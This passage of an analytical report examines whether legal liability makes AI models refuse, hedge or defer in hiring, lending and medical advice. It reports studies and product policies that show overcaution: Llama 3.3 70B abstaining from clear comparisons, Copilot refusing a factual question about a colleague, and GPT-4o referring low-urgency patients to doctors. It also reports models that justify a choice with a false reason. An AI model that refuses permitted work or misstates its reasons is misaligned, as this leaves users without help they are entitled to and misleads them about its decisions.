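| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 6% | 26% | 57% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 65% | 12% | 21% | 18% |

For eight of the nine models, the great majority of mistakes were abstentions, but the better models made few mistakes of any kind. GPT-5 abstained without good reason in 4% of the software pairs built from scratch. The figure rose to 13% when Castleman and colleagues used anonymized real résumés from an online forum, which were messier and harder to compare. Given 150 such pairs, GPT-5 would leave about 20 undecided and Llama 3.3 70B about 86.

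Most of the models do not seem to have learned a general reluctance to compare people, which would presumably make them abstain even when one candidate was clearly better. GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 83–90% of pairs when the two differed by one qualification, depending on which model had written the résumés, and in 98–99% when they differed by three. Its abstentions therefore came mostly in close cases, where a careful recruiter might also hesitate. Llama 3.3 70B is more likely to have a general reluctance, because it picked the better candidate in only 76–88% of pairs even when the two differed by three qualifications.

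The results also suggest that signs of race or sex don't make models abstain more. When résumés were equal, the models generally abstained less often if an award or membership stated the candidate's race or sex than if only a name hinted at it. A model that had learned to refuse at the mention of race should have abstained more often. The test is imperfect, though, because a model might treat one award as slightly more impressive than another.

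When two candidates were equally qualified and had explicit signs of race and sex, the models wrongly preferred a white man in 14% of the relevant pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When Castleman and colleagues removed the option of choosing neither, white men again had the lowest selection rates overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Some of these models therefore favor certain groups even when they can abstain. An employer that forbids abstention gets a decision on every pair, but some of those extra decisions will depend on race or sex.

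Castleman and colleagues think that models should lean toward abstaining in high-stakes decisions, because it is worse to wrongly deny a qualified person a job than to take up some of a recruiter's time with an undecided pair. They also suspect that training pushes models the other way by rewarding decisive answers. Some models abstained too little, describing two candidates as equally qualified and then picking one for an untrue reason, such as "better formatting".

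### Loans, and prompts that mention the law

There is less evidence on lending, and it is older. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, including mortgages, small-business loans, credit cards and job offers. They varied the age, race and sex of the person in each scenario, which produced 9,450 questions. Anthropic did not permit customers to use its models to automate such decisions in high-risk areas, but the model gave answers.

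The researchers asked for a yes or a no and measured the probability the model gave each word. They calculated how race, sex and age changed the odds of a yes, compared with a 60-year-old white man. On their scale, a score of +1 means a 50% chance of a yes rises to 73%. Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavored people over 60. The preferences were weaker when names alone suggested race and sex. The pattern was similar across most scenarios, so the loan questions do not stand out.

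Tamkin and colleagues came close to testing the effect of legal risk when they added a statement to some prompts that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. This reduced the average score to about 0.15, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of approval. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

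By contrast, GPT-3.5 continued to rate women and minority applicants higher when Gaebler and colleagues instructed it to follow the EEOC's anti-discrimination guidelines. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so either result might be specific to its setting.

Neither prompt mentioned liability for unequal results. Tamkin and colleagues told the model not to consider race or sex, which is essentially the rule against disparate treatment. A prompt about disparate impact would have to state that the lender could be liable even if the model ignored race. Such a prompt might lead the model to correct its decisions, favor some borrowers or decline to decide, but neither study tested this.

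### Why these experiments can miss refusals

A prompt that demands one word suppresses refusals and hedges. Gao and colleagues told every model to give no explanation, and they limited GPT-5.4-mini's replies to 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. Without those restrictions, that model might have responded with long warnings. They also dropped any reply that contained neither "yes" nor "no", so a refusal would be missing from the results instead of being counted as one.

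Tamkin and colleagues checked that "yes" and "no" together had more than 99% of the probability, on average. This confirmed that their format worked, but the format left little room for any other answer. The result doesn't show whether Claude 2.0 would have refused to approve mortgages in an ordinary conversation.

Employers often ask language models for something other than a yes-or-no answer. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that yes-or-no tests may predict real hiring outcomes poorly. They tested a two-stage process, which they based on interviews with companies that use language models to hire. First, an embedding model, which converts text into numbers, ranks résumés by their similarity to the job advertisement. Then a language model summarizes the top-ranked résumés.

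An embedding model cannot refuse or hedge, because it only produces numbers. The language model in the second stage can, but by then the first stage has already removed most of the applicants. The problems that Seshadri and colleagues found came mainly from the first stage. When they changed the name on a résumé that had ranked in the top five, the résumé dropped out of the top five almost half the time. Typing errors and formatting changes sometimes had effects as large as a change in race or sex. An employer could use such a system without ever seeing a refusal, even if the vendor had trained the second model to be very cautious.

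Hedging is also hard to separate from poor judgment. Webster tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. A tool that gives nearly every candidate the same score will score men and women similarly and so appear to pass a fairness test. It might do this because a developer trained it to avoid distinctions or because it cannot read a résumé properly. Only the first explanation would support the claim that liability makes models hedge.

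The findings are also limited by the age of the models tested. Castleman and colleagues tested none newer than GPT-5 and DeepSeek 3.1, both from 2025, and the newest model in the study by Gao and colleagues dates from April 2026. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 differed greatly, so the models of December 2026 may not behave like either.

### An experiment that would vary the liability

Researchers could combine the best features of these studies. They would use pairs of résumés in which they knew the better candidate, and loan files in which they knew whether the borrower had repaid. They would ask for a ranking or a recommendation in ordinary language, keep every reply, and give each model the same task under four prompts:

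1. The employer or lender is liable for unjustified unequal results, even if it did not intend them.
2. The employer or lender is liable only for intentional discrimination.
3. The developer of the model is liable for unjustified unequal results.
4. The employer or lender must keep records of its decisions for four years.

The last prompt is a control, because any mention of legal duties might make a model more cautious. Raters who did not know which prompt produced a reply would then classify it as a full answer, a hedge, a deferral or a refusal. The researchers would need about 1,140 replies per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 4%, a modest number compared with existing studies.

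They should also record accuracy and repeat the task with different names on the same résumés. If the first prompt led to more refusals than the second, that would support the claim that outcome-based liability makes models hold back. If refusals stayed the same but the model began to favor one group, that would support the Office of Legal Counsel's prediction instead.

A serious weakness of this experiment is that it would show only how a model responds to mentions of liability in a prompt, while a developer worried about liability would have acted much earlier, in training. A model trained to avoid judging applicants might refuse equally often under all four prompts. To learn how developers or lenders respond to legal risk, researchers would have to compare real products.

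One option is to compare car loans with mortgages before and after the July 2026 change to Regulation B, which left disparate-impact claims over mortgages in place. Let R be the share of legitimate questions that a lender's model refuses or hedges. The estimated effect of the change is

(R for car loans after − R before) − (R for mortgages after − R before).

If the rate fell from 8% to 5% for car loans and from 7% to 6% for mortgages, the estimate would be −2 percentage points. Subtracting the change for mortgages removes the effect of general improvements in the model, if those improvements affected both products equally. Researchers would need logs from before July, which probably only the lenders have.

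The lawsuits over the rule may give researchers a second chance to test the effect of liability. If a court restores the effects test, a lender worried about outcome-based liability should become more cautious about car loans again, but not about mortgages. Briefing in the first suit runs into January, so researchers still have time to record how lenders' products answer the same set of questions before a ruling.

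## What developers, vendors and employers have changed in their products

Companies reveal some of their product changes in technical documentation, terms of use and legal settlements. These documents contain a few clear refusals and many rules that require human review. When the Justice Department sued Meta over discrimination in housing advertising, Meta rebuilt its advertising system and kept it running.

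### Deferral by contract

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar customers from automating high-stakes actions in employment, credit and ten other areas without human review. An employer may still use an OpenAI model to rank 300 applicants if a person reviews the ranking before acting on it.

OpenAI is stricter about personal accounts. In most countries, its *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individuals to use output about a person for any purpose that could materially affect that person, including credit and employment decisions. There is no exception for human review, so a manager who pastes résumés into a personal ChatGPT account and follows its ranking breaks the terms, even after checking the ranking carefully. xAI's terms make a similar distinction between consumers and businesses.

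Anthropic's rules are the most detailed. Its *Usage Policy* covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" and approving, denying or setting the terms of a loan. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the applicant that AI helped produce the decision. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

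Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in employment, finance and similar fields, unless a human supervises them. An earlier version, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, listed automated decisions in these fields among its banned uses without mentioning supervision. The change appears to loosen the ban, though Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was introducing no new policies and would enforce the existing ones as before.

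Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in employment and credit, but it does not require human review. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps the ban. Customers can run these models on their own computers, where Meta would have trouble checking for human review. For models that Meta runs itself, the August 2026 terms recorded by ConductAtlas make customers responsible for how they use the outputs and for any resulting actions, and add a separate acceptable use policy. Terms quoted by ConductAtlas are stricter about data from Meta's own platforms and forbid using it to decide who is eligible for a job or credit.

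| Product | Hiring and credit decisions | Human review | What people must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, business account | Allowed with review | Required for high-stakes actions | No specific duty to tell applicants |
| ChatGPT, personal account | Banned if the output could materially affect the person | Does not lift the ban | No specific duty to tell applicants |
| Claude | Allowed with review and disclosure | By a qualified person who can change the recommendation | Applicants must learn that AI was used |
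| Google's generative AI | Harmful automated decisions banned without supervision | "Human supervision", which the policy does not define | No specific duty to tell applicants |
| Llama 3 | Discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct banned | No requirement | End users must learn of known dangers |

These rules use contracts to leave decisions to people, and a developer can adopt them without changing a model's answers. In a June 2026 statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) distinguished "policy-level restrictions" on customers from "model-level safeguards" against serious harm. It classed its ban on automating high-stakes decisions without human review as a policy-level restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor how customers use their services, but a recruiter's review usually happens outside the conversation with the model, so the developer may never learn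 whether it took place.

The contract can still reduce the help a careful employer gets. Anthropic does not apply its high-risk rules to internal summaries that make no recommendation, so an employer could avoid the review and disclosure requirements by asking for 300 summaries instead of a ranking. A vendor could do much the same under Colorado's new law.

### Why the developers wrote these rules

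Disparate-impact liability doesn't explain these policies well. Human review doesn't protect an employer from a disparate-impact claim, because the law applies to a recruiter's decisions too. Comparing selection rates by sex and race would be a more useful precaution, but none of the policies requires customers to do that. The policies also apply similar rules in fields where the main danger is a wrong answer rather than discrimination. Anthropic, for example, requires expert review of medical and tax advice.

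Anthropic's exceptions to human review fit the liability explanation better. The company waives review for some wholly favorable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for hiring someone or approving a loan. Disparate-impact law could explain the difference, since every favorable decision affects the selection rates. Two simpler reasons are that hiring one applicant usually means rejecting another, and that a loan that is too large can harm the borrower.

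The timing also makes it less likely that the companies were simply responding to federal law. OpenAI and Anthropic put their current rules into force in November 2026, after the federal government had abandoned most enforcement of disparate impact. Colorado's new law, which takes effect in January, may have had more influence. Anthropic describes a qualified reviewer with authority to change the result, which resembles Colorado's definition of meaningful human review. This is only weak evidence of Colorado's influence, because European data-protection law has long restricted decisions made entirely by machines.

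OpenAI's terms for personal accounts also require a business that uses one to cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues over that use, to the extent the law permits. A developer that can pass on the cost of a lawsuit has less incentive to make its model refuse. Colorado's law will limit such clauses, which could restore part of that incentive.

### Copilot's refusal to judge colleagues

Microsoft has gone beyond contract terms and built a restriction into its product. Its Copilot assistant in Teams, its online meeting software, can answer questions about what people said. In December 2024 Microsoft finished rolling out a setting that stops Copilot from judging the participants. According to Microsoft, the setting was off by default, and an organization could turn it on for a chosen group of users. For those users, Copilot would not answer certain questions that called for inferences about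 emotions or behavior, or for judgments of people.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024) shows the effect of this setting. When a user covered by the setting asked who had made the most positive contribution to a meeting, Copilot declined to answer. It answered the same question from a participant the setting did not cover. Because only one of the two users was refused, this small test separates the effect of the product's settings from that of the model's training. The setting also blocked a question about whether a named colleague was taking part in the meeting, which looks like over-refusal because the question is factual.

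In March 2026 Microsoft extended its block on Copilot evaluating workers' emotions to all users and retired the setting that controlled it (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats*, 2026). Organizations that had left the setting off lost a function they might have wanted. The change matters for employment because Microsoft also intended the block to stop Copilot from evaluating workers' performance.

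None of these documents names a law as the reason. The reported reason for the 2026 change is Microsoft's Responsible AI principles. The European Union's AI Act probably doesn't explain the original setting, although its ban on inferring emotions at work took effect on February 2, 2025, about six weeks after the rollout. The European Commission interprets that ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, while Copilot analyzed the words people spoke. The ban also would not explain why Copilot refuses to evaluate performance.

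The Act's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's policies, which closely follow its language in forbidding the inference of emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. According to its change log, OpenAI updated the policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on January 29, 2025, four days before the European ban began. If the Act prompted OpenAI's rule, it did so through a direct ban, which applies whether or not the results are unequal.

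Concern about discrimination may still have contributed to Copilot's refusal. Microsoft lists fairness among its principles and warns customers against uses of Copilot that could affect access to jobs or credit. It also advises customers who use Copilot for important decisions to let the people affected understand and appeal the outcome. A company might well block performance reviews for fear that they would be discriminatory, but it might also do so because it worried about privacy or about employees' anger at being judged by software.

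### HireVue and Zillow

HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, stopped using applicants' facial expressions to help score them but continued to score what they said. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company for unfair and deceptive practices, and warned that the assessments could be biased. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020 and announced the decision in January 2021.

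HireVue said that for most jobs, visual analysis added little to what language already revealed about an applicant's likely performance. That is a reason to drop the feature even without legal risk, but it would also matter in a disparate-impact case, because an employer would struggle to show that an input that added so little was a business necessity. Publicity gave HireVue another reason, and Illinois had begun requiring employers to get applicants' consent before AI analyzed their video interviews. HireVue's decision shows that a company can respond to pressure by removing a weak input, but it does not show how much liability for unequal outcomes contributed.

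In 2024 Zillow, an American property-listing company, released a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to detect questions that could lead a housing chatbot to give a discriminatory answer. The company that runs the chatbot decides how to respond to a flagged question. It might block the answer, which would be a refusal, or steer the user toward a lawful answer about prices or commuting times, which would be a redesign.

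The Fair Housing Act forbids "steering", or guiding buyers toward or away from neighborhoods because of race or another protected trait. A chatbot that recommends a neighborhood because of the buyer's race commits disparate treatment. This can happen in a single conversation, so a filter can catch it. A filter that reads one conversation at a time could not catch a disparate impact. Zillow's classifier is therefore good evidence that discrimination law can lead to filters, but not that disparate-impact liability does.

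### Meta's settlement over housing ads

The link between liability and a product change is much clearer in Meta's case. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta over how it delivered housing ads, alleging both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The settlement required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience, a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to add an algorithm that rebalances who sees each housing ad.

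Meta called this the Variance Reduction System, and it works in a loop.

1. After enough people have seen an ad, the system estimates the share of viewers in each group by sex and by race.
2. It compares those shares with the makeup of the audience eligible to see the ad.
3. It changes how aggressively the ad competes for later viewers, so as to narrow the gap.
4. It measures again and repeats the adjustment while the ad runs.

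The agreed targets covered housing ads that Meta had shown more than 300 times. By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring the gap between an ad's eligible audience and its actual viewers to 10 percentage points or less for 91.7% of those ads by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. For example, if half of the eligible audience were women but only 35% of the viewers were, the gap would be 15 percentage points.

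The settlement therefore led Meta to withdraw one part of its ad system and redesign another. The ads kept running, and Meta agreed to extend the new system to ads for jobs and credit. Supporters of disparate-impact liability can cite Meta as a company that repaired its system under legal pressure. The Office of Legal Counsel could reply that Meta adjusted its results to match the makeup of a population, which is close to the conduct the Office predicts. Both descriptions are fair, and neither involves a model refusing or hedging.

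Meta's case may not carry over to chatbots. An advertising system can show an ad to one more woman without taking it away from a man who has already seen it, but an employer with one vacancy can't correct a disparity so easily. Meta's system also made a great many decisions and measured their results, so Meta could detect a disparity that wouldn't be visible in a chatbot's answer to one manager. And Meta acted after the government had sued, whereas the usual argument about refusal is that companies hold back to avoid being sued. The settlement provided for court oversight until June 2026. Whether Meta relaxes the system now will help to show how much of the correction depended on legal pressure.

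### Employers that posted nothing

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit each year, post a summary with selection rates and ratios by sex and race, and notify candidates. The city has enforced these requirements since July 2023. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit found the running example's ratio of 0.72 could keep using the tool. But the employer would have to publish that ratio, and a rejected applicant could cite it in a Title VII suit.

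For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other 373. An employer without a report might have been breaking the law, might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, an employer can avoid the requirements if its recruiters give some other factor at least as much weight as the tool's score and the score does not override their conclusions.

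Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, so they can't tell from the missing reports how many employers left decisions to humans and how many only described their process that way.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found weak enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's hotline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

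Employers thus have an option that the argument about v > pL leaves out, which is to use the tool and disregard the rule. Let a be the cost of the audit, r the extra legal risk from publishing its results, d the chance that the city penalizes an employer that ignores the law, and F the total fine. An employer that cares only about cost will comply if

a + r < dF.

Suppose the audit costs $10,000 and publication adds $5,000 in expected liability. A fine of $1,500 a day for 100 days would total $150,000. If the chance of a penalty is 2%, ignoring the law costs $3,000 on average, while obeying it costs $15,000. Compliance is cheaper only if that chance exceeds 10%. Many employers obey laws without doing this calculation, but those that do it have little reason to abandon the tool or ask for a more cautious model.

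Applicants seldom know that a model rejected them and almost never see how it treated everyone else, so an employer may also think a discrimination suit is very unlikely and do nothing, even if the law is strict. But a Title VII class action could cost far more than a city fine, so employers that ignore Local Law 144 may still take federal liability seriously. Regular inspections give companies another reason to act, as the large lenders that described their testing to Black and colleagues knew.

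### What executives report and lawyers advise

Employers report more caution in surveys than appears in the New York record. In 2024 Littler, a law firm that represents employers, surveyed more than 330 senior executives in the United States. Nearly 85% were concerned about litigation over the use of AI in human resources, and 73% said their organizations were reducing that use because of regulatory uncertainty.

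These figures support the claim that legal risk discourages adoption, but not necessarily the claim about liability for discriminatory outcomes. "Regulatory uncertainty" could mean privacy rules, disclosure duties or doubt about which state's law applies. The executives also described what they were doing only in general terms and did not say which tools they had dropped.

Survey evidence on lending is less direct. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 financial firms in 2024, including banks and insurers. The firms ranked data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. British discrimination law differs from American law, so we can infer little from this about disparate impact in the United States, but it shows that much legal caution can come from rules other than discrimination law.

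Colorado's law gives employers a more specific reason for deferral. Proskauer (2026), a law firm that advises employers, suggests that they consider changing their AI tools, or how they use them, so that the tools do not "materially influence" decisions. The law's notice, record-keeping and review duties would then not apply. An employer that followed this advice might replace its ranking with summaries, or tell recruiters to give the ranking almost no weight.

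This is defensive design, since the purpose would be to avoid being covered by a law. But the incentive comes from the cost of disclosure and review, not from liability for unequal results.

### After the effects test ended

OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their rules in the months after the effects test under Regulation B ended in July 2026, and both still require human review of credit decisions. If fear of disparate-impact claims had been holding back AI in lending, some companies might have relaxed their rules once the test ended. Anthropic's list applies the same requirement to loans, mortgages and credit lines, although federal disparate-impact claims are still available for mortgages but not for most other credit.

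This is weak evidence about lenders themselves. Some may have loosened their chatbots' instructions or widened their use of automated approvals without announcing it. Lenders that review their models once a year may not have reconsidered them yet.

Some states still apply their own disparate-impact rules to car loans, which makes the comparison between car loans and mortgages less clear. Researchers could instead compare car loans in states with and without such rules. That would work only if lenders vary their products by state, because a uniform product would show no difference even if liability had shaped it.

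Proskauer raises the same possibility for employers, which may have to choose between applying Colorado's requirements only where they must and adopting them nationwide. Those requirements will also cover loans when they take effect on January 1, 2027, less than six months after the federal change. A lender that adds human review to its car loans next year could be responding to Colorado's requirements, to its model supplier's new terms or to the chance that a court will restore the effects test.

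## Defensive practice and defensive design in medicine and law

Economists have measured how doctors' work changes when the threat of a lawsuit goes away, but no one has measured this for hiring and lending models. Their best estimate is that malpractice liability leads doctors to provide about 5% more hospital care, much of it extra tests. They know far less about how often it leads doctors to turn patients away. Chatbots that answer medical and legal questions are a second comparison, and some of what is known about them is evidence against the idea that legal risk makes a model more cautious.

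### Extra tests and avoided patients

A doctor who fears a lawsuit can order a scan that the patient probably doesn't need, or refer the patient to a specialist, so that nobody can later say the doctor missed something. Researchers call this assurance behavior. The doctor can also give up risky operations or avoid patients who might sue, which researchers call avoidance behavior.

Assurance behavior resembles a model's hedging and deferral, and avoidance behavior resembles refusal. A referral passes the decision to someone else, and an unnecessary scan, like a page of warnings, protects the adviser more than the person who asked. The comparison is imperfect because a scan occasionally finds a tumor, while a standard warning about bias never identifies a better applicant.

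The best-known survey was conducted in Pennsylvania in May 2003, soon after several insurers had left the state and malpractice premiums had risen sharply. According to Newswise, David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed physicians in six specialties with a high risk of malpractice claims, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) reported that nine in ten of the 824 participants said they practiced defensive medicine. Fox News gave the exact figure as 93%, with 92% ordering extra tests, procedures or referrals. In the survey, 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

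### What happens when patients cannot sue

Surveys record what doctors say about their motives. Economists study how liability affects care by looking for cases where the law changed for some patients but not others.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, used the records of all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Over that period some states made malpractice suits less threatening, for example by capping damages, and others did not. Where reforms directly reduced the pressure on doctors, medical spending was 5–9% lower than it would otherwise have been. Deaths and complications did not change substantially, which suggests that the eliminated care had done patients little good.

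Other studies of damage caps found smaller effects or none. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2006 that caps lowered Medicare's hospital spending by 2.3%, and in 2009 Sloan and Shadle estimated a reduction of 3.7%, but neither result was statistically significant. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman examined the nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. They found no significant change in hospital spending and about 4% more spending on physicians' services, although the theory of defensive medicine predicts that caps reduce spending.

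Avoidance behavior might explain a rise in spending after caps on damages. Moghtaderi, Black and Farmer (2016), in *Medical Malpractice Reform and Defensive Medicine*, point out that caps could make doctors more willing to accept high-risk patients and perform high-risk procedures. Spending would then rise even if the same doctors ordered fewer needless tests. Because total spending combines the two responses, a study that finds no change may have missed a fall in both hedging and refusal.

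A damages cap only limits what a patient can win. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied a more drastic restriction in the U.S. military, where active-duty patients could not sue at all over negligent care in a military hospital. Their family members could sue over care in the same hospital, and both groups could sue over care in a civilian one. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* explains that few other settings offer such similar groups of patients with different rights.

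Soldiers are younger and fitter than many of their relatives, so simply comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of liability. Frakes and Gruber instead used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed both groups into civilian care. Soldiers gained the right to sue when they moved, while their families already had it. Any extra rise in spending on soldiers can therefore be attributed to liability. The proposed comparison of car loans with mortgages uses the same logic.

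Frakes and Gruber found that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients who could not sue. They call the evidence "suggestive", and it may understate the effect of personal liability because family members who sue over care in a military hospital sue the government, not the doctor. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of the researchers attributes much of the difference to diagnostic tests and says the overall effect on American health spending is limited.

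### Why surveys show more than spending records

A figure of 93% and a figure of 5% can both be right, since the survey counted doctors and the military study counted dollars. If 93% of doctors ordered needless tests for one patient in ten, and the tests added half to that patient's bill, spending would rise by

0.93 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 4.65%.

The survey also sampled the doctors most likely to report defensive practice, during a malpractice insurance crisis in their state. Some of them had a stake in the answer because they wanted the state to limit lawsuits. Even a candid doctor may not know why a scan seemed necessary. Habit, a worried patient, the fee and a dislike of uncertainty can also lead a doctor to order one, but fear of lawsuits is the most respectable reason to give. Surveys of companies, such as Littler's, have the same weakness.

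The doctors' fear seems real, though, even where the law gives them little reason for it. MDedge's *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps* describes research in *Health Affairs* in which defensive practice tracked how worried doctors were rather than whether their state capped damages. A company's lawyers could likewise overestimate the risk of a disparate-impact suit. If so, a model might become more cautious where the legal risk is small, and stay cautious even after a legislature or agency removes it.

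Malpractice law is based on negligence, so a doctor who meets the professional standard of care owes nothing when a patient does badly. Doctors order a scan and carry on treating the patient, much as the company in the worked example tests its model and then answers. They order too many scans because the standard is uncertain and an extra scan makes it easier to persuade a jury that they met it. Disparate-impact law also has an uncertain standard, business necessity, so some excess caution is plausible there. The medical evidence suggests that most of that caution would consist of additional precautions.

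### Fewer disclaimers, but not fewer referrals

If chatbots practiced a kind of defensive medicine, we would expect them to give disclaimers, which developers can easily add. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested a range of models on 500 medical questions and put each question to every model three times. The questions came from common internet searches about symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

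| Year of the model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is less smooth than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, included none. When Sharma and colleagues asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, the average share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025.

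Advice to see a doctor did not disappear in the same way. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real questions that patients had sent to online medical services. In July 2025 the models recommended consulting a professional in 881 of 908 answers, or 97%. The recommendations were more pressing for more serious symptoms, as they should be. But a doctor and a psychologist had judged 77 of the questions low-urgency, suitable for self-care or a later appointment, and GPT-4o told most of these patients to see a doctor too. That looks like excessive deferral, but the advice did not replace an answer, since GPT-4o's replies averaged 267 words.

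*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer audit, found much the same combination. In it, 41 models from eight developers gave 35,055 responses to questions about 19 mental health cases. About 85% of the responses recommended a professional and 11% carried a disclaimer, with no clear trend from one generation of models to the next. This leaves some doubt about whether disclaimers are still declining, at least for mental health, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had used them most.

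Measured disclaimer rates also depend heavily on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues did not count a suggestion to consult a physician. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, which counted statements that a medical team must review an X-ray, reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Rates vary by task too. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain that included ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, models gave disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers to questions with images.

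The model's statement that it was unqualified did become much less common, even though developers' legal risk did not fall. Congress passed no law in those years to protect developers from suits over bad medical advice. Legal pressure has since increased. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Greater legal risk evidently does not always produce more hedging.

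Liability could still have affected the disclaimers in ways that these figures don't capture. Across the image tests, more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (the correlation was −0.64), and a developer whose model makes fewer mistakes faces less legal risk from each answer. Developers may also have moved the warning somewhere else. Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have seen a notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's web page or a clause in the terms of use. Users may also have disliked the disclaimers, and developers may have cared more about that than about the small protection a disclaimer gives.

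Flathers and colleagues did find a form of hedging that legal risk might explain. They wrote every case in three versions, as a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one and a person describing themselves, and kept the symptoms and their severity the same. Many models answered clinicians as a colleague would and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. A clinician's question carries less legal risk for the developer because the clinician is responsible for the treatment. But a clinician can also judge whether a drug is suitable, which many patients cannot do, so a careful human adviser with no fear of a lawsuit would draw a similar distinction.

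The models were not especially inclined to refuse. Some questions asked whether the model would recommend any medications, or any apps, so it could simply answer "no". On these narrower questions, models more often named treatments that they rated as inappropriate when scoring a full list of options, though they usually attached conditions. If developers had trained them chiefly to avoid blame, one would expect them to answer "no" more readily.

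### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

In the autumn of 2025, many people believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT refuse whole categories of questions out of fear of liability. OpenAI had published new usage policies on October 29 that barred people from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. The betting platform Kalshi announced in a post it later deleted that ChatGPT would no longer provide legal or medical advice. The Post Millennial reported that OpenAI had introduced new restrictions to stop the chatbot from giving risky advice.

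The rule was not new. A copy of the policies printed on October 3 already contains OpenAI's sentence, and PPC Land describes a screenshot from March 2025 with the same restriction. OpenAI said it changed the policies in October to combine its rules for different products into one set. *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice* quotes Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, calling the reports "not true". OpenAI also said the model's behavior had not changed, according to The Decoder.

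Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) also reported three weeks later that ChatGPT still gave legal advice and would draft a contract on request. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients that the tools would continue to operate as before. Neither measured how often ChatGPT refused before and after October 29, so they could have missed a small change. The 2026 audit by Flathers and colleagues, which included OpenAI's models, nonetheless found that chatbots recommended treatments to patients.

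The policy appears to be a response to legal risk, but it works through the contract. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Anthony Davis, a specialist in legal ethics, explained that a client who sues for malpractice usually has to show that somebody agreed to give professional advice, and OpenAI can point out that its terms contain no such agreement. The company might also countersue a user for breaking the terms. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, doubted that anyone knew whether the strategy would succeed in court.

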